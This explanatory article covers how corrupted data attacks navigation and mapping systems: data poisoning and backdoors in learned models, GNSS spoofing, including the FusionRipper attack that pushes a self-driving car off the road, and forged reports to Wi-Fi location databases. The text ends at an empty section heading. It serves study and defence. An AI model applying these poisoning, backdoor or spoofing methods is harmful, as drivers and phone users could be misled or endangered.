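# Vulnerability of learned navigation and mapping systems to corrupted source data

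## How navigation and mapping systems depend on data

Navigation and mapping systems are software and services that work out where a device is, which roads surround it, how fast traffic is moving and, in an automated car, what nearby vehicles and pedestrians will do next. The device itself measures very little of this directly. A phone's map relies on satellite signals, a database of Wi-Fi equipment, roads that surveyors and volunteers have entered over many years, and the movements of other people's phones. An automated car also uses models trained on recordings of earlier drives. Outsiders supply much of this data, and no operator can check all of it.

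Corrupted data is data that is inaccurate because of error, fabrication or deliberate poisoning. It affects people who never saw the false entry when a system gives a position on the wrong street, reports a traffic jam on an empty road or indicates a lane line where no lane exists. How corrupted data leads to these errors depends on which part of the system received it.

### One journey and the data behind it

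A phone guiding a driver across a city first needs to determine its position. Global navigation satellite systems (GNSS), such as GPS and Galileo, broadcast timed radio signals. The phone's receiver measures how long each signal took to arrive, converts the delays into distances, and solves for the position and clock error that fit them, which normally takes four satellites. This step does not involve learning from past data. It relies on the signals received, so an attacker can change the result by transmitting false ones (spoofing), without altering a database.

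Indoors or between tall buildings, the phone can fall back on a Wi-Fi positioning system, which locates a device by looking up nearby Wi-Fi access points in a database of their coordinates. Those coordinates come largely from other phones, which recorded the same access points while they also had a satellite position. The data is crowdsourced, meaning that many users or their devices supply it, and the operator can verify few of them. A false satellite position on one phone can therefore enter the Wi-Fi database that a different phone consults later.

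The roads also come from a database. Surveyors, public agencies and volunteers enter them, and trained models increasingly trace roads and buildings from satellite and aerial images. The map entries these models produce look like any others.

Google says it estimates current traffic from aggregate location data from people navigating with Google Maps. This estimate summarises how fast phones are moving along each stretch of road. To predict the traffic a driver will meet twenty or fifty minutes later, Google adds historical patterns and machine learning. *ETA Prediction with Graph Neural Networks in Google Maps* (Derrow-Pinion, She et al., 2021) describes one such model, which Google put into production. The model, a graph neural network, treats the road network as connected segments and uses conditions on one segment to predict travel time on its neighbours. In cities like Sydney, it cut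 poor arrival-time estimates by more than 40% compared with the system it replaced.

The mix of live and stored data varies with the trip. According to Google's developer page *Roads Management Insights concepts*, short routes depend largely on current information, while roads with few live signals and the distant segments of longer routes rely on historical patterns. A false live report should therefore do most of its harm on short trips and on the first few streets of long ones. A false speed in the historical record can distort forecasts for as long as that record is used.

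A car that does some of the driving also depends on data from its own sensors. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) describes the usual processing steps. Cameras, radar, ultrasonic sensors and lidar (laser ranging) capture the scene, and software filters, synchronises and often fuses the readings. Machine-learning and rule-based algorithms then detect, classify and track objects, predict their behaviour, and pass the results to the software that plans and controls the drive. Trajectory prediction, which forecasts where nearby vehicles and pedestrians will move in the next few seconds, is part of this process, as is online map construction, in which the vehicle's model draws lane lines and road edges from its sensor data while driving. A vehicle or robot can also locate itself by visual place recognition, which matches the current camera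 image to stored images of known places, or by simultaneous localization and mapping (SLAM), which builds a map while estimating the vehicle's position in it.

| Part of the journey | What produces the answer | Data behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite position | A calculation | Signals arriving at that moment |
| Wi-Fi position | A database lookup | Access points that other devices reported earlier |
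| Road map | A database, partly filled by trained models | Surveys, volunteer edits, satellite and aerial images |
| Current traffic speed | A statistical estimate | Recent phone movements |
| Arrival time | A trained model | Live speeds and past journeys |
| Lane lines and other road users | Trained models, with some fixed rules | Recorded and labelled drives, plus live sensor readings |

The difference matters most when someone tries to repair the damage. An editor who finds a false road in a database can delete its record. A trained model has no such record, because each training example slightly changes thousands or millions of parameters. Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, considers the available remedies for a model already trained on bad data, such as pruning it or making it "unlearn" examples, immature and costly.

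### Error, fabrication and poisoning

Some data errors are unintentional. A phone can report a position one street over because satellite signals bounced off a glass tower. A map can lack a roundabout built after the map was made. A training set can contain thousands of examples of sunny motorways and hardly any of snow.

Fabrication means supplying data that no measurement produced. The fabricator may have no interest in the map. For example, a player who fakes a phone's location to cheat at a game also sends false movements to any service collecting them. Data poisoning means adding or changing data with the intent of making a model trained on it, or a database built from it, give wrong outputs.

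Definitions of data poisoning differ. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines it as an adversary's control over part of the training data, and its catalogue of attacks excludes flaws that cause inaccuracy without an adversary. Hershkovitz also counts the manipulation of upstream knowledge repositories, from which systems later learn or retrieve information. The wider definition is necessary for navigation, because a Wi-Fi lookup or a road database can give wrong answers for years even if no model has trained on it.

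Deliberate errors can be harder to filter out than accidental ones because an attacker can coordinate them. Independent errors tend to scatter, some too high and some too low, and a filter can catch the extreme ones. An attacker can make all the false points err in the same direction while keeping each one plausible. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) describes an attack that treats the defender's filters as constraints and searches for the most damaging points that still pass them. The paper also found that poisoned points need not fit the finished model badly, because the model has been trained on them, so a defender cannot simply discard the points that fit worst. Honest errors can also lean one way, as with the missing snow, which no filter will find because nobody recorded it.

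### Corruption in training and corruption in use

NIST classifies attacks by the stage at which they happen. Training-time corruption affects the data a model learns from, while run-time corruption affects the data it receives in use and leaves the model unchanged.

*Threat modelling geospatial machine learning systems*, a 2021 analysis by F-Secure, uses a thought experiment to show how the same attack can work during training or after it. The experiment imagines a model that counts cars in satellite images of a shop's car park. Software shrinks each image before it reaches the model, and many shrinking methods give most of the weight to a small subset of pixels. In the paper's example, an image with those pixels altered shows a full car park at its original 2048 by 1294 pixels but a half-empty one at 256 by 162. If such images enter the training set, human labellers count the cars in the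 large version while the model trains on the small one, so it learns from wrong counts. If an attacker instead alters an image that a trained model is about to process, only that image's count is wrong.

In much of navigation, training and use happen together. In a traffic layer, for example, each new report changes what the next driver sees. Other models that retrain on data from their own operation can also be corrupted while in use. NIST cites attack detectors in industrial plants, which often retrain on recent readings to keep up with slow changes in the machinery. This lets an intruder feed in the signals of corrupted sensors until the detector accepts them as normal.

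Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI*, trace this loop in robots and vehicles that predict the future before they act. Their main example is the backdoor, a planted association that makes a model misbehave when a chosen pattern, the trigger, appears and behave normally otherwise. Poisoned demonstrations, captions or maps implant the association, which lies dormant through ordinary testing. When an object or road layout activates it, the system makes a bad prediction or a bad move, and may then store that outcome as legitimate experience and learn from it again. A backdoor therefore involves both stages, since the attacker has to corrupt the training data and later get the trigger in front of the model.

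### What attackers want, know and can reach

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) uses a model that tells stop signs from speed-limit signs to show how attackers' aims differ. An indiscriminate attack shifts the boundary between the two classes, so that the model classifies stop signs in general as speed-limit signs. A targeted attack leaves the boundary almost unchanged but makes the model misclassify one particular stop sign. With a backdoor, the model classifies clean signs correctly but misclassifies any stop sign that carries the trigger.

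Indiscriminate poisoning of a city's traffic service would make its reported speeds useless everywhere, while a targeted attack might only make one street look jammed. NIST notes that indiscriminate poisoning usually shows up in standard measures of accuracy, because it has to lower them to succeed, and calls targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging" to defend against. An operator who checks average accuracy over a million road segments will not notice an error in one of them.

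Attackers also differ in what they know. To measure the worst case, researchers often assume a white-box attack, in which the attacker knows everything, including the training data and the model's internal settings. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about how the system works inside but may be able to send it queries and see the answers. An attacker can also build a substitute model, design poisoned data to work against it, and hope that the data also works against the real system. Cinà and colleagues describe this as the usual approach to attacking learning systems whose details are secret.

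Attackers can use a service's published results to improve the false data they send it. The survey *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes an experiment by Li and colleagues on TruthFinder, a method for resolving conflicts between contributors' reports. The simulated attackers saw only their own devices' readings and TruthFinder's published results. Using reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error with rewards, they improved with each attempt while staying hidden among the honest contributors. A live traffic map could give attackers the same kind of feedback, since anyone can send a report and then look at the map.

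An attacker's access matters at least as much as their knowledge. An attacker could break into a company's servers, but most of the data in the journey above arrives by routes open to the public, such as a phone with an app, an account on a map-editing site, or a radio transmitter near a receiver. Sometimes the access is partial. For example, an attacker might supply a driving image but have no control over the lane labels, which the company's own staff add, so the image alone must do the damage. Researchers call this clean-label poisoning. Planting a backdoor this way typically takes more poisoned examples, although NIST considers the scenario more realistic.

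### Poisoning as a formula

Cinà and colleagues write poisoning as one optimisation problem nested inside another. In slightly simplified notation:

$$\max_{D_p \in \Delta} \; G(\theta^\star) \qquad \text{where} \qquad \theta^\star \in \arg\min_{\theta} \; \mathcal{L}(D \cup D_p,\; \theta)$$

- $D$ is the clean data, and $D_p$ is the data the attacker adds. $D \cup D_p$ is the two together, which is all the operator sees.
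- $\Delta$ is the set of additions open to the attacker. It expresses the limits: how many false entries, how extreme, and what the operator's checks will let through.
- $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly a given setting of them fits the data. $\arg\min$ picks the setting with the smallest misfit, $\theta^\star$, which is the model the operator ends up with.
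- $G$ scores how well that model serves the attacker.

The operator on the right fits the model to the data in good faith, and the attacker on the left chooses which data to add, knowing this. For an indiscriminate attack, $G$ is the model's error on clean test cases. For a targeted attack, $G$ is high when the model gets the chosen cases wrong in the way the attacker wants and gets everything else right. A backdoor attack uses the same score as a targeted one, with the trigger present in the chosen cases.

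Solving the problem exactly takes a lot of computation, because in principle the attacker must retrain the model to test each candidate set of additions. Many attacks on large networks skip the search and add a fixed trigger to some training examples, which requires far less computation but can be easier to detect.

The damage a small $D_p$ can do depends heavily on the dataset. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) tested models protected by a simple outlier filter. On a set of film reviews, 3% poisoned data raised the error rate from 12% to 23%, while models trained on two image datasets resisted poisoning well. In 2022, Cinà and colleagues considered it unclear whether indiscriminate poisoning could seriously damage deep neural networks in practice, because the attacks then known required control of a large share of the training data. Targeted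 attacks and backdoors can succeed with a much smaller share.

### Five honest reports and a few false ones

The formula covers simple statistics as well as neural networks. Suppose five phones on a road report speeds of 58, 59, 60, 61 and 62 km/h, and the service needs a single speed for the road. That speed is the whole model, $\theta$. If misfit is the sum of squared differences from the reports, the best fit is their mean, 60. If misfit is the sum of absolute differences, the best fit is the median, the middle value, which is also 60.

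Now an attacker adds one report of 5 km/h. The mean becomes 305 divided by 6, or 50.8. The median of six values lies halfway between the middle two, 59 and 60, so it slips only to 59.5. More false reports of 5 have these effects:

| False reports | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60 |
| 1 | 50.8 | 59.5 |
| 4 | 35.6 | 58 |
| 5 | 32.5 | 31.5 |
| 6 | 30 | 5 |

Even one false report shifts the mean, though the limits in $\Delta$ restrict how far. If the service rejects negative speeds, a single report can pull the mean no lower than 50. The median hardly moves while most reports are honest. With four false reports and five honest ones, it is still a speed that a real driver reported. With six false reports and five honest ones, it falls to exactly the number the attacker sent and is further from the truth than the mean. A filter that discards reports far from the middle would then make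 matters worse, because the honest reports have become the outliers.

Robust averaging fails once false reports are the majority, so an attack depends on how many identities the attacker can fake. Outnumbering five phones that report correctly takes six fake ones, but on a quiet street at night with one real car, two are enough. Relying on historical speeds where live signals are few, as Google does, should weaken this attack, but it also makes the system slower to react to a real jam.

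### Three questions for any system

Crowd-sensing systems collect readings from volunteers' devices. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* attributes their exposure to weak control over contributors' identities. Open access matters less if each person can contribute only once. But if one computer can simulate hundreds of phones that the service counts as separate real users (Sybil devices), these can easily outnumber the honest contributors, and the median relies on an honest majority.

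How long false data affects a system depends on the type of data and where it is stored. A spoofed satellite signal stops misleading the receiver soon after the transmission ends, unless a database has stored the resulting position. A traffic report becomes outdated as newer ones arrive. A false road or access point can stay until someone corrects it, and a poisoned model remains faulty until its owner retrains or replaces it. Hershkovitz adds that a manipulation can lie inactive until a crisis or a particular trigger activates it, so a long period without trouble is weak evidence that the data is sound.

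Independent evidence, such as roadside camera recordings, could expose false reports even when they outnumber honest ones. Such evidence need not be precise. *Road Traffic Poisoning of Navigation Apps* (2020) proposes that a vehicle use mobile-network signals to separately estimate its position. The estimate is too rough for navigation but accurate enough to contradict a satellite position far from it. The paper concedes that an adversary can falsify the extra readings too, but the adversary must then keep several sources of false data consistent with one another.

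## False satellite-navigation signals

Interference with satellite-navigation signals is now nearly constant in northern Norway and around the Baltic Sea. It disrupts aircraft, bus timetables and mobile networks.

### How timing becomes a position

Each satellite times its signals with an atomic clock, but the receiver that measures their delay has only a quartz oscillator. Liu and Papadimitratos (2025), in *Guardian Positioning System (GPS) for Location Based Services*, note that the oscillator's drift can add hundreds of metres of error to the measured distances within seconds. Engineers therefore call such a distance a pseudorange. In simplified notation, the pseudorange to satellite $j$ is

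$$\rho_j = \lVert p - s_j \rVert + c\,b + \varepsilon_j$$

- $p$ is the receiver's position, and $s_j$ is the satellite's.
- $c$ is the speed of light, and $b$ is the error of the receiver's clock, which is the same for every satellite.
- $\varepsilon_j$ covers smaller errors, such as delays in the atmosphere.

The receiver needs four such equations to find its three coordinates and $b$. Light travels about 300 metres in a microsecond, so a signal that arrives a tenth of a microsecond late makes its satellite seem 30 metres further away. Anyone who controls the apparent arrival times of enough signals can therefore set the position that the receiver calculates.

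Civilian signals are easy to imitate because their format is public and most carry no proof of origin. They are also weak after travelling some 20,000 km from orbit, so a transmitter on the ground can easily overpower them. Some satellites now authenticate their messages, but Liu and Papadimitratos note that few receivers support this yet and that an attacker can still record genuine signals and replay them.

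Jamming drowns the real signals in noise, so the receiver loses its position, which a user can notice. Under spoofing, the receiver continues to produce coordinates that look normal. In a third method, meaconing, the attacker receives the real signals, then delays, amplifies and rebroadcasts them. The equation shows why this works even though the attacker forges nothing. The extra delay is the same for every satellite, so the receiver attributes it to its own clock, $b$. The remaining distances are those from the satellites to the attacker's antenna, so the receiver reports that antenna's position as its own.

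### The scale of interference in 2025 and 2026

In May 2026 Darius Kuliešius, deputy head of Lithuania's communications regulator, told Reuters that Russia had 36 spoofing antennas in Kaliningrad, its exclave between Lithuania and Poland, up from three in early 2025. He put their reach at 450 km. According to The Straits Times' *Russia can falsify GPS signals deep into Europe, Lithuania says*, the regulator's map shows false signals reaching all three Baltic states, most of Poland, and parts of Finland, Sweden and Belarus.

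The regulator is the only source for both numbers. Early reports did not explain how the range was calculated, but LB.ua's *У Литві заявили що Росія може підміняти GPS-сигнали до 450 км* (2026) and Dziennik.pl's *Rosja fałszuje сygnały GPS?* describe it as an estimate based on disruptions in aviation surveillance, in which aircraft broadcast the positions they get from satellite navigation.

That basis limits what can be inferred from the figure, because aircraft are far easier to reach than cars. By the usual approximation for the radio horizon, an antenna 30 metres high has a line of sight of about 450 km to an airliner at an altitude of 11 km, but less than 30 km to a car. The Lithuanian range is therefore plausible for aircraft but is little guide to whether phones in Riga are affected. Alexander Litreev, a cybersecurity specialist whom The Insider interviewed, called the estimate "quite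 realistic" but doubted that the signals would get through hills, buildings and forests to the ground there. Interference does affect receivers on the ground closer to the border. Kuliešius said that online bus schedules in Klaipėda, 50 km from the border, stop working during spikes of interference because they rely on tracking buses by GPS.

Interference over a wide area can also come from many small transmitters rather than a few powerful ones. In ERR News' *GPS interference across the Baltic region is eroding satellite navigation reliability*, Ivo Müürsepp of Tallinn University of Technology describes an allegedly large network of small jammers across the border from Estonia, some in mobile-phone towers, each covering a radius of about 25 km.

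Polish researchers reached conclusions similar to Lithuania's. They found that, at cruising altitude, more than two thirds of Poland is within range of transmitters in Kaliningrad and on ships of Russia's "shadow fleet", according to Spider's Web's *Nowa fala ataków na sygnał GPS w Polsce. Nie ufajcie nawigacji*. One of the three researchers works for Poland's defence ministry, so this estimate also comes partly from a government that accuses Russia. The Polish Space Agency is developing a pilot network of 100 sensors to monitor the interference. In July 2025, another Polish group provided more direct evidence of its origin by tracing jamming to two military sites in Kaliningrad, both close to known electronic-warfare units, The Insider reports.

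Lithuania, Estonia, Finland and Poland blame Russia. Norwegian airspace has been affected too. In September 2025 a Widerøe airliner had to abandon a landing in low cloud at Vardø, about 40 miles from the Russian coast, while Russian forces were exercising nearby. Undark's *GPS Is Vulnerable. New Technology May Be Required* reports that European officials suspected those forces of jamming. Moscow denies such accusations and calls them a Western smear campaign.

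The accusers also disagree about motive. Kuliešius calls the interference a "provocation against European security", while Müürsepp thinks its main purpose is to protect Russian sites from drones. Kuliešius himself has observed that the interference spikes during Ukrainian drone attacks on Russia, which fits Müürsepp's explanation.

The most widely quoted figure for civil aviation is an estimate by the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) that GPS spoofing rose by 500% between January and August 2024, as reported in Gaur's *Battle To Control GPS And Radio Signals Raises Civilian Safety Concerns*. OpsGroup, an association of aviation staff, counted about 300 spoofed flights a day in January 2024 and about 1,500 in August. If UNIDIR relied on that count, its figure should be about 400%, because the August count was five times the January count.

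Gaur reports that the 2026 crisis in the Middle East brought the highest concentration of maritime jamming on record. During the war that followed US and Israeli attacks on Iran, media reports described more jamming and spoofing in the Strait of Hormuz and the Gulf of Aden, which raised the risk of collisions. Gaur does not identify who transmitted the signals. International radio rules offer little remedy because those of the International Telecommunication Union exclude military uses of radio frequencies.

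### Why a confident false source can win

Automated cars rarely rely on satellites alone. They combine them with lidar, which matches laser scans to a stored map, and with motion sensors that measure acceleration and turning. This is sensor fusion, and the most common method is the Kalman filter, which weights each source by its reported uncertainty. For a car's sideways position, one update is

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + K(z - x), \qquad K = \frac{P}{P + R}$$

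Here $x$ is the filter's current estimate and $P$ its variance (the square of its typical error), while $z$ is a new measurement and $R$ the variance reported with it. When $P$ is much smaller than $R$, $K$ is close to 0 and the estimate barely changes. When $P$ is much larger than $R$, $K$ is close to 1 and the new estimate is close to $z$.

Most filters also discard outliers. A common test rejects a measurement if $(z-x)^2/(P+R)$ exceeds 3.841. This looks like protection against spoofing, but the limit depends on the same uncertainties. Suppose a false satellite position claims a typical error of 10 cm:

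| Filter's own typical error | Weight $K$ | Largest gap that passes the test | Largest shift from one reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 0.5 | 28 cm | 14 cm |
| 30 cm | 0.9 | 62 cm | 56 cm |

When a Kalman filter becomes less certain, it accepts larger errors in the readings it receives and gives those readings more weight, so one false reading can shift its estimate four times as far. An attacker had to outnumber the phones sending accurate data to control the median of traffic reports, but a single source can outweigh the others in a Kalman filter if it reports high precision when the others do not.

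Shen, Won and colleagues (2020), in *Drift with Devil*, showed that this happens with real sensor data. They studied Baidu's Apollo, a self-driving system then used in Chinese robotaxis, whose fusion software normally located a car to within about 5 cm. They searched exhaustively for the most damaging sequence of false satellite positions in ten-second stretches of a recorded drive. In 71% of the stretches, even the worst sequence moved the estimated position by less than half a metre, because lidar corrected it five times between satellite readings. But in 14%, the error passed two metres and grew exponentially, because the false positions had pulled the estimate so far that the software began to reject the correct lidar readings as outliers.

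These failures occurred when ordinary sensor noise and imperfect map matching made the filter and lidar estimates both relatively uncertain. On a simulated drive without noise, the worst attack moved the position estimate by less than 8 cm.

An attacker cannot directly observe when the filter's estimate is uncertain. In FusionRipper, an attack by Shen and colleagues, the attacker therefore applies a small constant offset and watches the car from a vehicle behind. If the car drifts unusually far from the centre of its lane, the filter's estimate is probably uncertain, and the attacker rapidly increases the offset. On six recorded drives, when the attacker had two minutes, the best settings took the car off the road in at least 97% of attempts and into the oncoming lane in at least 91%. On the Apollo recording, the two stages together forced the car off the road in 98% of attempts, compared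 with 14% for the constant offset alone and 10% for the rapid increase alone.

The headline success rates are higher than an attacker could expect in advance, because the researchers chose the best settings for each recording afterwards. With settings found beforehand, success averaged 84% for leaving the road and 81% for crossing into oncoming traffic. The researchers also replayed recordings rather than spoofing a moving car, and assumed the attacker could follow the victim closely and track its position precisely. However, five of the six recordings lacked the map that Apollo's lidar needs, so the researchers substituted perfect lidar positions, which should have made the attack harder.

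Shen and colleagues assumed, as was then usual, that a car used its cameras to detect obstacles and its positioning software to detect that it was leaving the road. *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving* (2023) proposes using lane detection as a defence. If the camera shows the car crossing a lane line while the positioning software places it in the middle of the lane, the two conflict, and a satellite spoofer does not control the camera. The defence works only where the lane lines are visible, and cameras have their own weaknesses.

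### Why phones followed the false position

A phone has more sources to compare than most cars do, including satellites, Wi-Fi, mobile networks, Bluetooth and motion sensors. Liu and Papadimitratos found that phones still followed spoofed satellite signals. An Android phone's location service combines the sources into one position, and satellite positions usually have a much smaller reported error than Wi-Fi ones. The spoofed positions also had a small reported error, so the combined position was close to the false one even though the network-based position was different.

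The researchers also jammed the satellite signal, which made phones fall back on Wi-Fi, and then replayed the identifiers of access points from another place. Neither Android nor iOS warned the user that the phone's position now relied only on network signals. In a third demonstration, the researchers falsified satellite, Wi-Fi and internet-address data together, and a phone in Europe calculated its location as Hong Kong. A security check that compares several sources will accept such a position, because the falsified sources agree.

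Liu and Papadimitratos's defence extends a method from aviation called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM), which computes positions from different subsets of satellites and looks for disagreement. Their version forms subsets within each type of source. It works on the assumption that an attacker cannot block every genuine signal, so some subsets will contain only honest data. The steps are as follows:

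1. The phone collects distance estimates to satellites, access points, mobile masts, Bluetooth devices and internet servers. For the network sources these are rough, since signal strength is a poor guide to distance.
2. It computes a position and an uncertainty from each subset. Ten access points, taken at least three at a time, give 968 subsets, so the phone tests only a random sample.
3. It smooths each series of positions and requires it to fit the movement that the phone's own sensors measured.
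4. It calculates how well the position that apps receive, $p$, fits all these results.

The final score is

$$f(p) = 1 - \left( \prod_{m=1}^{M} \left( \prod_{l=1}^{L_m} f_{l,m}(p) \right)^{1/L_m} \right)^{1/M}$$

where $f_{l,m}(p)$ is the probability density that subset $l$ of source type $m$ assigns to $p$, $L_m$ is the number of subsets of that type, and $M$ is the number of types. A score above a chosen threshold raises an alarm. The inner average gives each type of source equal weight, so hundreds of Wi-Fi subsets cannot outvote the satellites merely by their number. Because the formula multiplies, one type of source that finds $p$ very improbable can raise the score sharply, whereas in a Kalman filter a confident false source could drown it out. The honest source must still be precise enough to notice. If Wi-Fi locates a phone only to within 200 metres, a false position 50 metres away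 fits it well.

The researchers tested the method on two datasets. At Jammertest 2024, an event in Norway where the authorities permit live interference, they recorded 68 drives with four models of Android phone under real jamming and spoofing. To test coordinated attacks, they recorded three walks of about 1.5 km in Stockholm, spoofed the satellite signals inside a shielded box, and mixed network readings from a different route into the phone's data. They counted a satellite position as spoofed if it was more than 30 metres from the true position.

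On the Norwegian drives, the method detected between 86% and 90% of spoofed intervals at a false positive rate of 10%, depending on how many subsets it sampled. At false positive rates between 5% and 10%, its detection rate on those drives was 18 to 24% higher than that of methods based on Google's combined location or on network positions, and up to 58% higher on the coordinated attacks. It raised its first alarm within four seconds on average, and each check took less than a second on the two phone chips tested.

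A false positive rate of 5% is still high for a detector that runs all day. At one check a second, it would raise about 180 false alarms in every hour without an attack. An app could wait for several alarms in a row, but would then react more slowly. The method also needs plenty of other signals, which a phone on an empty rural road may not have. Liu and Papadimitratos say that subtler attacks still need testing. In Norway, false satellite positions had even corrupted the comparison data by entering the crowdsourced database that network positioning uses. Network positioning errors, normally under 200 metres, mostly rose to between 600 and 700 metres.

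### Learned detectors away from their training data

Researchers can train a model on examples of clean and spoofed signals instead of specifying what a consistent position looks like. Published accuracies often exceed 95%, but most come from tests on the same kind of data used for training. *Meta-Learning Based Radio Frequency Fingerprinting for GNSS Spoofing Detection* (Marata, Sankari and colleagues, 2025) lists twelve earlier detectors, ten of which had not been tested on a different dataset.

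The two exceptions did much worse on unfamiliar attacks. A 2024 detector by Iqbal and colleagues scored above 99% when its training and test recordings from TEXBAT, a public collection of spoofing attacks, were similar. When the recordings differed, its accuracy ranged from 62% to 78%, and Marata and colleagues cite a result of 44% on one recording. Earlier detectors by Marata and colleagues ranged from 52% to 99.9%, and did better after training on complex attacks than on simple ones.

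Marata and colleagues' new detector looks for the small imperfections that each transmitter's hardware leaves in its signal, which differ between a satellite and a spoofer's radio. They report more than 95% accuracy across TEXBAT and a second public collection, after adapting the model to a small sample of each new dataset. The result shows that the detector can learn a new attack from a few recorded examples, but not that it would catch the attack the first time.

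*High-Order Liquid Evidence Encoding for Gradual GNSS Spoofing Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Sabir, Pang and Ashraf, 2026) reports a stricter test of a change of place. The detector compares the movement between successive satellite positions with the movement that the car's own sensors measured. A neural network then examines the gap between the two, how fast the gap is changing, and whether that change is speeding up. This should expose gradual attacks in which every position looks plausible, provided the attacker cannot also falsify the motion sensors.

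The researchers trained the detector on drives at one location and applied it unchanged at another, where trees partly blocked the sky:

| | Same location | New location |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofed readings missed | 4.3% | 0.06% |
| Clean readings wrongly flagged | 0.9% | 12.6% |

Four standard neural networks, trained and tested the same way, showed the same pattern, with false positive rates between 9% and 13% at the new location. The two best had lower rates there than the new design, although the new design had outperformed them at the original location. Both locations come from one research project's dataset, so the test is weaker evidence of how the networks would perform with unfamiliar receivers or attackers.

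False alarms matter more on the road, where spoofing is rarer than in this test, in which a quarter of the readings at the new location were spoofed. If one reading in a thousand were spoofed, about one alarm in ten would be genuine at the detector's original location and fewer than one in a hundred at the new one, so a driver would soon learn to ignore the detector.

These gaps are hard to close because detectors have few real attacks to learn from. Spoofing is illegal in most settings, and few researchers can record it in many places. *Deep Sequence-to-Sequence Models for GNSS Spoofing Detection* (2025) describes a generator that places two types of simulated attack at random points on Earth. This lets a detector train on far more locations, but the researchers also tested their models on generated data, so the results depend on how closely the simulation resembles a real spoofer. *Self-Supervised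 Federated GNSS Spoofing Detection with Opportunistic Data* (2025) also links poor generalisation to a lack of well-labelled recordings.

The false alarms in Sabir and colleagues' test look easier to fix than the missed attacks in the TEXBAT results. At the new location, their detector still almost always scored spoofed readings higher than clean ones, so a higher threshold would have removed most of the errors. An operator could set that threshold from ordinary drives in each area, without recording any attacks. Around the Baltic, though, the operator would first have to check that those drives were free of spoofing.

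## Forged reports in Wi-Fi location databases

During the Norwegian tests, false satellite positions entered the crowdsourced database that phones use for network positioning, although nobody was targeting it. Researchers have also altered such databases on purpose, and some of the damage lasted for months after they stopped.

### How phones fill the database they consult

Every Wi-Fi access point broadcasts a hardware identifier so that nearby devices can find it. In *Surveilling the Masses with Wi-Fi-Based Positioning Systems*, Rye and Levin (2024) describe how Apple and Google use these identifiers as landmarks. A phone that already knows its position, from satellites or mobile masts, periodically sends Apple or Google its coordinates, along with the identifiers and signal strengths of the access points it detects. Once enough devices have reported an identifier for long enough, the company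 adds it to its database with an estimated location. Phones can then look up their position from nearby access points, which saves power because they need not use their satellite receivers.

A phone must send Google the identifiers of at least two access points. Google then calculates the phone's position and returns only the result. Apple returns the coordinates of the access points and leaves the calculation to the phone. It also sends the coordinates of up to 400 others nearby, presumably so that the phone does not have to send another request as its owner walks around.

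Any transmitter can broadcast any identifier, so access points are easy to imitate. An attacker near a victim can mislead the victim's phone this way, but the phone recovers soon after the transmitter stops. If the attacker broadcasts the copied identifiers somewhere else, phones there report them to the database provider, which may then change the recorded location of the real access points. People near the real access points then get a wrong position, even though there is no unusual signal around them.

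### The Skyhook study of 2009

Early iPhones and iPods relied on a Wi-Fi location database run by Skyhook. Researchers at ETH Zurich showed in *Attacks on public WLAN-based positioning systems* (2009) that outsiders could alter it. According to a technical report on the same work, *iPhone and iPod Location Spoofing* by Tippenhauer, Rasmussen and colleagues (2012), this was possible because Skyhook, which collected data by driving vehicles through cities, also accepted entries from users and learned from the location requests that devices sent.

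The researchers made their first false entry by accident. They had tricked an iPod on their campus into showing a position about 1 km away by copying identifiers from the city centre. The iPod was connected to the internet through an access point that Skyhook had not yet recorded. Its location request listed this access point alongside the copied identifiers, so Skyhook added the access point to its database with a location in the city centre.

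Tippenhauer and colleagues then broadcast the same identifier on campus for several days. Phones there included it in their ordinary requests, and Skyhook moved the entry to the campus. This showed that an entry follows the reports, but it was an easy case because the access point had been on campus all along, so no genuine reports from the city centre contradicted the new location. They acknowledged that relocation works only where phones use the service much more often at the new location than at the old one.

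Apple replaced Skyhook with its own database the following year. The study did not test whether false reports could override a steady supply of true ones.

### Whether providers accept forged reports

In *WILD Attack*, Zhu, Han and colleagues (2026) tested forged reports on four databases. Google, Apple and A-Map (a Chinese map service also known as Gaode) build theirs from reports that phones send automatically. The fourth, WiGLE, consists of observations that volunteers submit.

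The researchers first invented five identifiers that belonged to no real access point and appeared in none of the databases. They broadcast these at one place, where three phones detected and reported them in the usual way. For comparison, they installed five new access points at the same place and had the phones report those too.

Google took 10 to 14 days to record the invented access points, Apple and A-Map about 7 days, and WiGLE less than 30 minutes. Real access points took almost the same time, so the providers apparently did not distinguish between them. The test was small, but the result is plausible because only the identifiers in each forged report were false. The report came from a real phone running ordinary software and gave the phone's actual coordinates.

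### Rules for conflicting reports

A real access point continues to produce true reports while an attacker forges others, so the provider has to choose between two locations. Zhu and colleagues studied how it chooses by reporting the same invented identifiers from two places at once and varying the distance between the two places.

Google merged reports from places less than about 200 metres apart. When the two places were 183 metres apart, entries appeared at a point between them after 8 days instead of the usual 13. When they were 392 metres apart, entries took 23 days to appear, and each was within 20 metres of one of the two places.

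The researchers then set the places 2.5 km apart and used up to ten phones at each. Google recorded the access points wherever more phones reported them. When the researchers had more phones report from the other place, Google moved the existing entries there.

When phones reported the same access point from two places, Apple and A-Map created no entry for it in over a month, even with ten phones at one place and one at the other. They deleted existing entries within days of receiving conflicting reports. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the services do this because an access point seen in two distant places may be a mobile hotspot, which would be useless as a landmark.

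On WiGLE, every report shifted the access point's recorded location. After one report from the first place, about ten reports from the second place moved the recorded location all the way there. An unweighted average of the eleven reports would have been about 230 metres short of the second place, so WiGLE probably gives recent reports more weight or discards outliers.

The following example shows how differently these rules respond to an attack. Suppose 20 true reports place an access point correctly and an attacker adds false ones from 5 km away:

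| Rule | With 5 false reports | With 30 false reports |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the majority | Correct | 5 km off |
| Average all reports | 1 km off | 3 km off |
| Delete on conflict | No entry | No entry |

The first two rules behave much like the median and mean road speeds in the earlier example. Under deletion, the number of true reports doesn't matter.

### Thirty days of false reports

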